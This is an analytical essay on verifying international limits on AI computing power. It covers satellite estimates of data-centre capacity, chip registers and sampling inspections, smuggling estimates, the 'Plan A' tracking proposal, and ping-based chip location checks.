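"IT power" is the power available to the computing equipment. The overhead allows for heat from anything else, such as lighting. To get the whole facility's power, Epoch AI multiplies IT power by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and usually by 1.4 for everyone else.

A Google building in Omaha provides a good test. It has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model put their capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit gave the flow of cooling water as 144,480 gallons a minute. By the industry's usual conversion, three gallons a minute carry away about 4.4 kilowatts of heat:

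144,480 ÷ 3 × 4.396 kW ≈ 212 megawatts

The agreement is not always so close. Product specifications suggest that true cooling capacity could be half or double the model's figure, but Epoch AI's estimates have fallen between 77% and 118% of the reference values it could find. That range somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI adjusted the model using the same reference data. Further analysis suggests that an estimate of IT power is within a factor of 1.4 about 80% of the time.

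Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Independent sources help catch such mistakes. For each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six estimates of total power ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147. Checks by other groups would also help, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI's public method does not explain in detail how to analyse the images. The research firm SemiAnalysis sells a similar model to companies.

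Estimating the number of chips adds more uncertainty. If Epoch AI doesn't know which chips a site uses, it infers the type from the chips the owner had bought by the time the building opened. It then divides the site's IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the power used by the server and network.

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes a site with three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. The northern zone has far fewer cooling towers than the others, so Cottier and Bye concluded that it probably does not hold powerful AI chips. The cooling equipment on four finished buildings in the other zones could support 286 megawatts of IT power.

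Epoch AI then reduced this figure from 286 megawatts to about 217, because only about 76% of racks in the area were reportedly occupied. It subtracted another 46 megawatts for one of the four buildings, which had shown no sign of operating, leaving about 170. The evidence that the other three were running was water vapour above a cooling tower in one image, coloured smears in others where fans had moved while the satellite was recording, and cars outside one of the buildings.

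Cottier and Bye used Huawei's sales to estimate that the Horinger site had about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C has about 0.76 times the speed of an H100, so the total is around 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much computing capacity.

That comparison holds up well. If the estimate for Colossus 2 is right, Horinger is only about 12% of its size even at the top of the interval. But the interval is too wide to show whether Horinger exceeds a threshold of 100,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei and the local government discuss Horinger in public, and a secret site would be harder to estimate. An inspectorate can use outside estimates to decide where to look, but someone still has to count the chips to determine whether a site exceeds a threshold like that one.

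It is also hard to tell from images who owns or uses a site. Another data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 221 megawatts of IT power and the computing capacity of 123,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* lists its chips as "possibly" belonging to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. A rule that adds together all of one owner's chips, wherever they are, would need firmer evidence of who owns them.

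### Can anyone prove that nothing is hidden?

Harack and colleagues list the "asymmetric burden of proof" for negative claims among the challenges of AI verification. A single photograph can show that a state has a hidden cluster, but no single photograph can show that it has none. Set out in steps, the sceptical argument is:

1. The claim that a state has no undeclared site covers every building, tunnel and ship under its control.
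2. Every method of detection relies on a trace, such as heat, a payment or a talkative employee.
3. For every trace, there is some size of cluster, or some amount of effort at concealment, that makes it too faint to notice.
4. A search that finds nothing is therefore what one would expect if there were no site, but also if there were a well-hidden one.
5. So no search can prove that there is no hidden site.

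The argument is sound, but it shows only that detection cannot be certain. States sign arms control treaties without certainty, but they need to know how likely a violation of a given size is to escape notice.

Suppose there are five independent signals, say images, power data, financial records, whistleblowers and intelligence. Each has only a 40% chance of revealing a particular large site. The chance that all five miss it is 0.6^5, or about 8%, so the site has a 92% chance of coming to light. An inspectorate that began with a 20% suspicion that the site existed, and then found nothing, should lower that suspicion to about 2%:

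(0.2 × 0.078) ÷ (0.2 × 0.078 + 0.8) ≈ 0.02

The chance of detection depends heavily on whether the signals are independent. Burying a cluster could hide it from both satellites and aircraft, and a generator on the site would also take it off the grid. If such measures reduce five signals to three, the chance of detection falls from 92% to 78%.

Baker and colleagues point out in reply that hiding one signal often strengthens another. A state could put a data centre under water to avoid satellites, but few companies know how to build one, and each employee of the contractor would be another possible source of information. Digging a large underground hall takes more money and more accomplices than building a shed. The digging might also be visible from above, although Scher and Thiergart caution that such signs may not be enough to distinguish a data centre from other underground construction.

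Suppose a violator spreads 100,000 chips over twenty sites of 5,000, each with a 10% chance of discovery. If those chances are independent, the chance that at least one site is discovered is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. Splitting the cluster therefore gives less protection than it might seem to, though finding one site would expose only a twentieth of the chips, and the government could blame a rogue company.

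The case for combining signals is weakest for a single small cluster. If each of the five signals has a 5% chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one does is only 23%. The chances could easily be that low for a cluster of about 16 H100s, the threshold in the MIRI draft, because a few servers need little power, money or staff.

Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar conclusion but don't give a probability. They think a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal, but that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 if a state tries hard to hide them. They also give a rough upper limit on the number of hidden chips. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of the rest. That would leave around a million chips unaccounted for, still enough for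 several very large clusters. If states tracked every new chip from the factory, inspectors would only have to search for chips that existed when the agreement began.

### How false alarms add up

An inspectorate also has to avoid accusing innocent operators, which gets harder the more sites it screens. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide above 0.1 megawatts, excluding factories and cryptocurrency mines.

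Suppose an inspectorate screens 5,000 undeclared sites, two of which contain hidden clusters. Its image classifier flags 90% of hidden clusters and wrongly flags 3% of ordinary sites.

- Correct flags: 2 × 0.9 = 1.8
- False flags: 4,998 × 0.03 ≈ 150
- Share of flags that are correct: 1.8 ÷ 151.8 ≈ 1.2%

The classifier is quite accurate, and yet about 99 of every 100 flagged sites are innocent, simply because hidden clusters are so rare.

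The earlier calculation for five signals is less reassuring once false alarms are included, because it counted a site as found if any one signal pointed to it. If each signal also flags 3% of ordinary sites, about 14% of those sites, or roughly 700 of the 5,000, will set off at least one. If the inspectorate acted only when two signals agreed, false alarms would fall to about 42, but the chance of catching a given cluster would also fall from 92% to 66%.

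Even 42 is optimistic, because false alarms aren't independent either. A cryptocurrency mine has fans, gives off heat and uses a steady supply of electricity, so it could set off three signals at once. More images would not help much here. Records and people would help more, and the mine's operator has an unusually good way to clear it of suspicion, since anyone can quickly check whether its output is genuine.

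The simplest way to reduce the number of suspicious sites is to have large ordinary data centres and other heavy users of electricity register with their own governments in advance. The inspectorate could then compare the sites it flags with the register and set most of them aside. For the rest, Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspectorate first ask for an explanation, then carry out a focused investigation, which might include a visit, and only later demand a temporary shutdown or impose partial penalties.

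### Checking the design during construction

A hidden cluster may also be inside a declared data centre. Five thousand extra H100s in a site of 100,000 would add 7 megawatts to the site's power demand of 140, an increase of 5%. Estimates of power demand based on cooling equipment are often wrong by more than that, so satellite images could not establish whether the extra chips were there.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, considers two ways an operator might hide chips. It might put them in a room that it has declared to contain none, or it might build a secret room. Nuclear safeguards, the IAEA's checks that civilian nuclear material does not go into weapons, are a model for the second case. Under a practice called design information verification, the agency compares what it has learned about a facility's design with the actual building. Its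 inspectors visit during construction, partly to check for hidden rooms or pipes.

In a version for AI, the operator might submit floor plans and the planned capacity of the power supply, cooling and network to the inspectorate before construction. Inspectors would visit while cables and pipes were still exposed, measure the rooms, and trace the main power and cooling lines. They would return before the operator installed the chips. Epoch AI found that earlier buildings at Horinger took about two years on average from the start of the shell to nearly full operation, so there would be time for several visits.

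The inspectors would also compare the building's capacity with its declared use. If an operator planned to install 100,000 H100s, which need about 140 megawatts, but ordered power and cooling for 180, the extra 40 megawatts could run about 28,000 more chips. That would be a good reason to ask what the extra capacity was for and to check the site again later. It wouldn't prove that the operator intended to cheat, because operators often leave room to expand and install spare equipment in case something fails.

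Design checks work best for new buildings. In an existing data centre, inspectors would have to compare old drawings with finished walls, and an operator could convert an office or storeroom after the last design visit. Baker therefore pairs the checks with "undeclared item inspections", in which inspectors look for chips in places that supposedly have none. Satellite images could reveal later extensions.

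Baker suggests the same two checks for warehouses where owners store AI chips, to make sure nobody is running them there. The electricity connection would be an obvious place to start, because a warehouse with a 200-kilowatt supply could run only about 140 H100s, even if it held 10,000 in crates.

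## Counting chips and keeping the count accurate

Inspectors who can account for every chip have much less need to search for hidden data centres. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart propose monitoring both chips and data centres, but they expect chips to be the more reliable target because AI chips pass through a narrow supply chain. Inspectors would first locate each chip, for example at the factory or during an initial inspection, and then keep it under watch. They could start immediately with site visits, chip counts and cameras if they had a right of entry.

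### Setting up the register

The inspectorate needs a register with one entry for every chip. It could build one in five steps.

1. Each operator makes an opening declaration that lists its chips by type, serial number, building, rack and server, and names their owner.
2. Chip designers, factories and server builders hand over their production and sales records. The inspectorate compares these with the declarations to find chips that operators left out.
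3. Inspectors visit and check the serial numbers against the list. At a large site they check a random sample.
4. They put tamper-evident seals on the racks and cameras at the doors and loading docks, so that they don't have to repeat the whole count at every visit.
5. From then on, everyone who delivers, repairs, sells or scraps a chip reports it.

The second step requires records from more than one company. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes an older method, in which employees watched a production run and followed every sealed crate to its destination. That was expensive,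 open to abuse and would be hard to repeat for millions of chips. Matching two companies' records is cheaper, and both companies would have to lie for a false entry to match.

| Event | Who reports it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Seller and buyer, separately | The serial numbers in both reports must match |
| Repair | Operator and repairer | The chip stays on the operator's account until the repairer confirms receipt, and any replacement gets its own entry |
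| Resale | Both parties | The seller remains responsible until the buyer confirms |
| Scrapping | Operator | An inspector watches the destruction |

Printed serial numbers are weak evidence by themselves. In written testimony to a House committee, Allen cited a report that smugglers expecting an inspection had copied serial numbers from servers already in China onto other machines. A central register would expose a copied number if both machines were on it, but not if the original had already left the system. Inspectors should therefore also compare the label with the serial number read electronically from the chip.

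A register shows where a chip is, but not who benefits from it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which might run cloud services for an American company or belong to a training cluster whose controller has ties to China. The article criticizes real-time tracking, which is far more demanding than a register with periodic updates, but its example is still a good reason to record the operator and main tenants along with the address.

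### The balance equation

Once the register exists, the inspectorate can work out how many chips a site should have:

opening stock + receipts − shipments − scrap = closing stock

Suppose a site starts the year with 100,000 chips, receives 12,000, ships out 3,000 and scraps 500. It should have 108,500. If inspectors find 108,350, 150 chips are unaccounted for.

Nuclear inspectors do the same calculation for uranium and plutonium and call the remainder "material unaccounted for". They must tolerate some of it, because material sticks to pipes and every measurement has an error. Chips come in whole numbers, so an accurate register should leave no remainder. Chips also have serial numbers, so inspectors would have a list of the 150 missing chips and could trace each one.

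A remainder doesn't prove cheating. A crate may be in transit, a technician may have swapped a board without recording the new number, or the inspectors may have miscounted. The chips may also have been stolen, or the operator may have moved them to a hidden site. The inspectorate should first ask for an explanation of each serial number, and how urgently it asks should depend on the rule it is enforcing. At the useful speed that Scher and colleagues assume for an H100, 10^15 operations a second, 150 of them would reach the MIRI draft's ban at 10^24 operations in about 77 days but would need 21 years to reach 10^26.

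Small remainders can add up. If each of 100 sites lost 150 chips a quarter, 60,000 would disappear in a year. Honest mistakes should produce surpluses about as often as shortages, so a site that is always short deserves a closer look even if each shortage is small. A surplus needs explaining too, because it may mean chips are arriving from an undeclared source.

Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to press reports quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, which leaves a remainder of about 50,000, more than a third of the imports. Epoch AI treats these chips as suspected smuggling, but its model allows for the possibility that none of them went to China.

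Mismatches between two countries' customs records can also point to smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The gap is a good lead, but it doesn't establish how many chips were smuggled, because trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods that only pass through a port.

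### How many chips to check

Inspectors don't need to look at all 100,000 chips in a large site. They can draw serial numbers at random from the declaration, go to the rack where each chip should be, and see whether it is there. If some share of the declared chips is missing:

chance of finding at least one gap = 1 − (1 − share missing)^(number of checks)

If 1,000 of 100,000 chips are missing, each random check has a 1% chance of finding a missing one. The chance that 300 checks all miss is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so inspectors have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 100 are missing, the same 95% chance takes about 2,995 checks when inspectors can draw the same chip twice, or about 2,950 when they cross off each chip as they go.

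| Chips missing from 100,000 | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 |
| 1,000 | about 300 |
| 100 | about 2,950 |
| 10 | about 25,900 |
| 1 | 95,000 |

The inspectorate therefore has to decide how many missing chips would matter. On the assumptions used earlier, a 90-day run of 10^26 operations takes about 13,000 H100s. Twenty-two checks would probably reveal the gap if all of those chips came from one site of 100,000. A run of 10^24 operations over the same period takes about 130 chips, and finding a gap of that size would take around 2,300 checks.

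A violator gains less than one might expect by taking chips from many sites. Suppose a state removes 1,000 chips from each of 13 sites that should hold 100,000, and inspectors make 22 checks at every site. Each of the 286 checks has a 1% chance of finding a chip missing, so the chance that at least one succeeds is still about 94%. This holds only if inspectors visit all 13 sites, and at about the same time, because otherwise the state could move chips from one site to the next ahead of them.

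The checks also have to be spread out within each site. Many AI chips sit in servers of eight, so 100,000 chips fill 12,500 servers. Opening 38 servers and counting all eight chips in each gives about 300 checks for much less work, but it can easily miss the removal of whole servers. If the operator removed 1,000 chips by taking out 125 servers, each server checked has only a 1% chance of being one of them, and the chance of finding a gap falls to about 32%. If it took one chip from each of 1,000 servers, inspectors who opened 38 servers would find a gap 96% of the time. Inspectors can't know in advance which method a cheat used, so they should draw their 300 chips from across the whole site.

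Sampling from the operator's list can't find chips that aren't on it. To look for those, inspectors also have to choose racks at random and check that every chip in them is on the list. They should choose both samples after they arrive and stop all movement of chips until they have finished checking.

### When the chips are sealed in racks

In new data centres, an inspector often can't see the chips. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a common design, holds 72 chips in 18 trays of four. A metal plate with coolant running through it covers each chip. To look inside a tray, a technician has to move its work elsewhere, cut the power, disconnect the coolant and slide the tray out. Reading the marking on a chip would also require removing the plate, which risks some damage.

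If each tray takes half an hour to check, 300 checks take 150 hours, or about four days for five teams working eight hours a day. The same teams would need 37 days for 2,950 checks. Pulling out trays could also interrupt a training run that uses the whole cluster, and an operator would reasonably object to losing several weeks of work at every inspection.

Software can read every chip's serial number within minutes, but the operator controls the computers that relay the results. Tavenner reports that CSET's researchers compared inventory software with physical, mail-in and video inspections and with several kinds of remote location check. They judged that only physical inspections and ping-based location verification, which times a signal to the chip and back, were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable enough for enforcing export controls. Inventory software is still useful for updating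 the list of chips between visits, but inspectors would have to open some trays to confirm what it reported.

Seals would save more time. Inspectors could look inside each tray once, at the server factory or during installation, and then seal it. On later visits they would only check the seals, which at a minute each would take about 49 hours for 2,950 trays. Repairs are the weak point, because each one breaks a seal. If 2% of chips fail each year, a site with 100,000 would need 2,000 repairs, or about 40 a week. A large site would probably need a resident inspector to witness repairs and reseal the trays. Sealing trays would also be better than sealing whole racks, since opening a sealed rack to replace one faulty chip would mean checking the other 71 again.

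Inspectors can also test a closed tray by disconnecting it from the network, so that it can't pass work to chips elsewhere, and giving it a timed calculation. A tray with three chips instead of four would take about a third longer.

### Chips sold before the register existed

The opening declaration is the weakest part of the system. Chip designers and server builders can usually name their first customers, but to trace chips beyond those customers, inspectors have to follow old invoices through resellers, some of which have closed.

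Broken chips make this harder. If companies sold 20 million chips before the register began, and owners threw away 2% without keeping a record, 400,000 chips would be missing from the count. A state that had hidden chips could say they were among these, and the inspectorate could rarely disprove it. One remedy is an amnesty, in which owners could register any chip by a deadline without explaining how they got it. After the deadline, having an unregistered chip would itself be a violation. An amnesty would reward some smugglers, but an accurate list seems more valuable to a treaty than punishing old export offences.

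The problem also shrinks if the industry keeps growing. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, today's chips will make up 30% of capacity in one year, 9% in two and 3% in three. Starting a factory register now would therefore make a later treaty much easier to verify, even if nobody traced the old chips. If a treaty stopped chip production, new chips would no longer dilute the old stock, and inspectors would have to worry about it for as long as the chips still worked.

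The register should record each type of chip as well as a total in H100-equivalents. By April 2025 Chinese buyers had legally bought about 1.5 million H20s, a chip that Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. These amount to only about 224,000 H100-equivalents. But the H20 has a lot of memory bandwidth for its speed, and ChinaTalk says it is arguably better than the H100 for inference. A register that kept only the total would badly understate these chips' value for inference.

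### How many chips went to China illegally

Smuggled chips are the hardest part of the old stock to count, because their paper trail ends at a false customer. Tavenner cites an estimate that over 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. The estimate comes from Isabel Juniewicz at Epoch AI, whose median was 466,000 chips, with a 90% interval from 211,000 to 1,086,000. Many of the chips were newer than the H100, so her median for computing capacity was about 660,000 H100-equivalents. That is roughly 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025 and a third of China's.

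Juniewicz made two estimates and combined them. The first starts with chips that, according to prosecutors or journalists, left the legal supply chain. These allegations cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, most of them in the Megaspeed case and an American indictment of Supermicro employees. The model discounts for false or exaggerated allegations, then scales the total up for undetected smuggling. The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells. Its median is about 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 for the first.

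The result depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is publicly alleged. Epoch AI assumes between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but nobody has good evidence for choosing a figure within that range. If the allegations were all true and covered 80% of the smuggling, the total would be about 350,000 H100-equivalents. If they covered 10%, it would be 2.8 million.

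Other estimates are similar, but their agreement is weaker support than it looks because they aren't independent. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, estimated about 140,000 chips for 2024, with an interval from about 20,000 to 800,000. In the CNAS report, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s, although CNAS (2025) calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure to estimate 452,000 H100-equivalents for both years, and Epoch AI based its grey-market estimate on the CNAS method. I am confident that the number is in the hundreds of thousands, but not that it is closer to 450,000 than to 250,000.

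Better records could narrow the range. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company filings to trace likely routes, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. An inspectorate with access to both sides' customs and sales records could do this systematically.

### The stockpile in Hong Kong

Even legal chips can be hard to locate. About 600,000 Nvidia H200s are in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to mainland China, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026). Washington permits sales to approved Chinese customers, but Beijing has not approved large-scale imports. Several big Chinese internet companies have each received about 10,000, and small quantities have travelled by indirect routes.

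An H200 is about as fast as an H100 and has more memory, so the stockpile amounts to roughly 600,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as many as Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled in two years. The report is also hard to reconcile with Treasury Secretary Bessent's statement two weeks later that Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s. Export licences don't resolve the conflict, because they don't show how many chips arrived. Crawford (2026) notes in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* that the US Commerce Department approved the sale of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, and that there is no public count of deliveries.

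In a register, the seller would have recorded these chips as shipped, but no buyer would have recorded them as received. They would drop out of the total unless the rules kept them on someone's account until they arrived. A treaty would also need a rule on whether China's declaration should include chips in Hong Kong.

### Plan A and its missing 1.5%

In July, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, announced a scenario called "Plan A" in *AI 2040*. They present it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay building AI that far exceeds human ability until 2040. The deal depends on each country knowing where the other's chips are.

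Scott Alexander, who wrote some of Plan A but is not a listed co-author, explains its tracking scheme in *Introducing Plan A* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Chip companies would sell only to licensed customers, and auditors from both countries would work in the factories. The two governments would find existing chips by checking customer records and looking for large data centres. They would then move nearly all of them to licensed data centres called "whitesites", where the other side's auditors could install and check monitoring equipment. The AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips.

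The remaining 1.5% would be about 510,000 H100-equivalents, based on the earlier rough estimate of 34 million worldwide. The table also shows the remainder for China alone, whose stock at the end of 2025 was about 2 million on Epoch AI's figures, and for the world at the start of 2029 if growth continues at 3.3-fold a year. The last column assumes that each H100-equivalent performs 10^15 useful operations a second and that all the hidden chips work together.

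| Stock, in H100-equivalents | 1.5% of it | Time to perform 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| China, end of 2025: 2 million | 30,000 | 39 days |
| World, late 2026: 34 million | 510,000 | 2 days |
| World, start of 2029: 370 million | 5.6 million | 5 hours |

A regime that tracked 98.5% of chips could not enforce a fixed cap of 10^26 operations. Plan A aims to keep any secret project far behind the open ones, rather than relying on such a cap. The AI Futures Project calculates that a country that hid 1.5% of its computing power would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

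That calculation depends on how fast algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the operations needed for a given capability fall by two-thirds each year. If that continued, after about four years 1.5% of the chips could do what all of them could do at the start. Alexander acknowledges the danger and thinks cheap measures could slow such progress, but not stop it. The AI Futures Project's plan, *AI 2040*, would also make the problem worse by making all AI research public, because a secret project could then use every improvement that the open projects discovered.

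It would be hard for a state to use all the hidden chips at once without being discovered. Outsiders can't reliably find a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, but 510,000 would fill 51 such sites. If each site had an independent 10% chance of discovery, the chance that at least one would be found is over 99%. The state might instead keep most of the chips in storage, where they would be harder to find but useless until it decided to break the agreement.

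Accounting for 98.5% of chips is not realistic today. Smuggled chips alone made up about 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, twice the 1.5% that the target allows to go unaccounted for, and about a third of China's stock. The Chinese government could probably find many of them, but it would also have a reason to hide them. The target could be within reach by 2029, when the same 660,000 H100-equivalents of smuggled chips would be about 0.2% of the projected stock. This assumes that smuggling doesn't grow with the industry, which in practice means registering new chips from the factory well before the deal. The target looks optimistic if governments wait until 2029 to start.

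### Does a chip register require a surveillance state?

Several critics of Plan A said that tracking every AI chip would create an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". They worry partly that a government required to find every chip could use the search to justify much broader powers.

Alexander's reply in Astral Codex Ten, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, lists what the plan requires. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would register and accept inspections, and customers would need permission to resell. Data centres that train AI would publish basic facts about their work and let others verify the code they run. Eventually the chips would also contain software that let either government stop them.

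Alexander compares this with American rules for controlled medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies register and accept inspections, and every sale to a patient goes into a database that doctors can consult. He admits that the system causes a lot of paperwork and occasional serious shortages, but notes that it hasn't turned the country into a dictatorship. He thinks AI chips should be easier to regulate because fewer factories make them. An H100 costs about $40,000, so the rules would not reach ordinary laptops and phones. He guesses that chip prices would rise by a few percent and that the industry, now about average in how heavily it is regulated, would become one of the most regulated in the United States.

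He concedes some larger drawbacks. Plan A would ban training new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If production of consumer hardware roughly doubled, governments might also have to limit or tax it until manufacturers redesigned the chips so they couldn't train AI.

I think the reply answers the objection to counting. A register of large clusters would mostly list the property of a few very large companies, and governments already require comparable records for medicines and bank payments. The reply is less convincing about the software that lets a foreign government stop a chip, because the rules for medicines include no similar power. The comparison also weakens as the threshold falls. At 16 H100-equivalents, the register would include university laboratories and small firms, and inspectors looking for unregistered chips would have to search the kinds of buildings where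 a few servers could be hidden.

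## Checking a chip's location from a distance

A register lists where every chip should be, but inspectors can't visit every site each week to confirm it. Ping-based location verification lets them check remotely between visits. A trusted server sends a signal to a chip over a network and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves the chip is nearby.

### How a ping limits the distance

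The trusted server, which researchers call a landmark, stands at a known location. The check has four steps.

1. The landmark sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the signature.
3. The landmark stops the timer and checks the signature, which confirms which chip replied.
4. The landmark converts the time into a maximum distance.

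The random number has to be new each time. Otherwise a cheat could record the chip's answers and replay them from a computer next to the landmark. The conversion in the last step is:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, the figure that *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* uses. If the reply arrives 1 millisecond after the request is sent, the chip is at most 200 × 1 ÷ 2 = 100 km away. We divide by two because the signal travels both ways.

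The chip is probably much closer than the calculated distance, because cables rarely run straight, routers add delay, and the chip needs time to sign its reply. Extra delay only increases the calculated distance, so it can't make a distant chip look near. If congestion doubles the round trip to 2 milliseconds, the measurement shows only that the chip is within 200 km, which is less useful but still true. The verifier can reduce the effect of congestion by pinging many times and using the fastest reply. If congestion spoils half of all pings at random, it will spoil all ten pings in a set only about once in a thousand sets.

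The same reasoning applies if an operator slows the replies on purpose. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out that this would widen the area where the chip could be, perhaps to the whole globe, which would look suspicious.

A loose limit on a chip's distance is often enough for export controls. The island of Hainan, the Chinese province nearest to Singapore, is almost 2,000 km away, and light in fibre takes about 20 milliseconds to get there and back. A reply that reaches a landmark in Singapore within 5 milliseconds puts the chip at most 500 km away, so it can't be in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland. But the reply doesn't show whether the chip is in Singapore or in Johor Bahru, a Malaysian city about 25 km away.

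Several landmarks can narrow the area. If two landmarks 600 km apart time a chip's replies at 3.2 and 3.4 milliseconds, the chip is within 320 km of the first and 340 km of the second. It must be where circles of those radii overlap, an area 60 km wide and about 275 km long.

Strictly speaking, the verifier should use the speed of light in air, about 300 km per millisecond, because a determined cheat could build a radio link. A round trip of one millisecond then means the chip is at most 150 km away.

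Verifiers can get a tighter estimate of a chip's distance by allowing for the usual delays on a route. This works with honest operators, but it no longer guarantees that the chip is within the estimated distance. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), warns about dark fibre, private cable that carries no other traffic. Suppose a verifier assumes an effective speed of 100 km per millisecond because ordinary connections average that. A reply in 2 milliseconds would suggest a distance of at most 100 km, but a chip on dark fibre could be 200 km away.

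### Keys, landmarks and the register

The timing is the most secure part of the system, because no signal can travel faster than light. The method also assumes that nobody can copy the chip's key, that the landmark's operator is honest, and that the verifier knows which chips to ping.

If a smuggler copied a chip's key to a small computer near the landmark, the computer could answer every ping while the chip trained a model on another continent. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told AI Frontiers that Nvidia puts the key on the chip itself, where it is difficult to remove. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, are less confident that a key would stay secure against an attacker with physical access. They propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in its behaviour. Their prototype recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests,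 which can't show whether the fingerprints stay distinct among millions of chips.

If every chip has its own key, copying keys would be much more practical for a small cluster than a large one. Suppose a specialised laboratory takes a day to extract one key. A 90-day training run of 10^26 operations uses 13,000 H100s, and ten laboratories would need about three and a half years to extract all their keys. A 90-day run of 10^24 operations uses 130 H100s, and the same laboratories would need 13 days.

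Landmarks raise a political problem as well as a technical one. If a host state could secretly move a landmark or alter its clock, the measurements would be worthless. The verifier also needs landmarks fairly close to the chips, because a single landmark can't narrow a chip's location to a radius smaller than the distance between them. The United States can rent servers in Malaysia as landmarks for checking exported chips. But to check chips in Inner Mongolia to within 50 km, it would need a landmark inside China that the Chinese government could not tamper with, and China would need the same in Texas to check chips there.

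IAPS thinks delay-based checks would deter most smugglers, but that moderately or highly advanced adversaries could still manipulate them. Adding a central chip register would make large-scale cheating impractical for most non-state actors. A treaty between rival powers is mainly concerned with states, so delay-based checks would provide weaker evidence under such a treaty than they do against a shell company.

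### The CSET study

*Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen (CSET, September 2026), is the most thorough comparison of ways to check a chip's location. It examined five categories of method and found that only physical inspections and one form of geolocation, the ping, were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable enough. Feldgoise told Tavenner that every other method fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy.

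Geolocation itself includes three quite different techniques. The accuracy figures below come from IAPS.

| Technique | How it works | Accuracy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | The chip's equipment calculates its position from satellite signals and reports it | About 3–100 m | Walls block the signals, and equipment costing about $200 can fake them |
| Network topology | The equipment reports nearby networks, such as phone masts or Wi-Fi | About 50–500 m in most cities | It relies on insecure public systems |
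| Ping | A landmark times a signed reply | About 10–1,000 km | It is imprecise and needs secure landmarks |

The more precise techniques are easier to fake because they rely on what the equipment reports about itself. CSET preferred a rough estimate of location that is harder to fake.

According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), CSET estimates that pings can locate a chip to within about 20 miles (32 km) at best. A circle with that radius covers about 3,200 square kilometres, more than four times the area of Singapore. To achieve this accuracy, the verifier needs a landmark close by and has to know almost exactly how long the chip takes to sign, because light in fibre covers 32 km and back in only 0.32 milliseconds.

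CSET then compared the two methods that had passed, pings and physical inspections. It simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would probably detect. Pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in every scenario.

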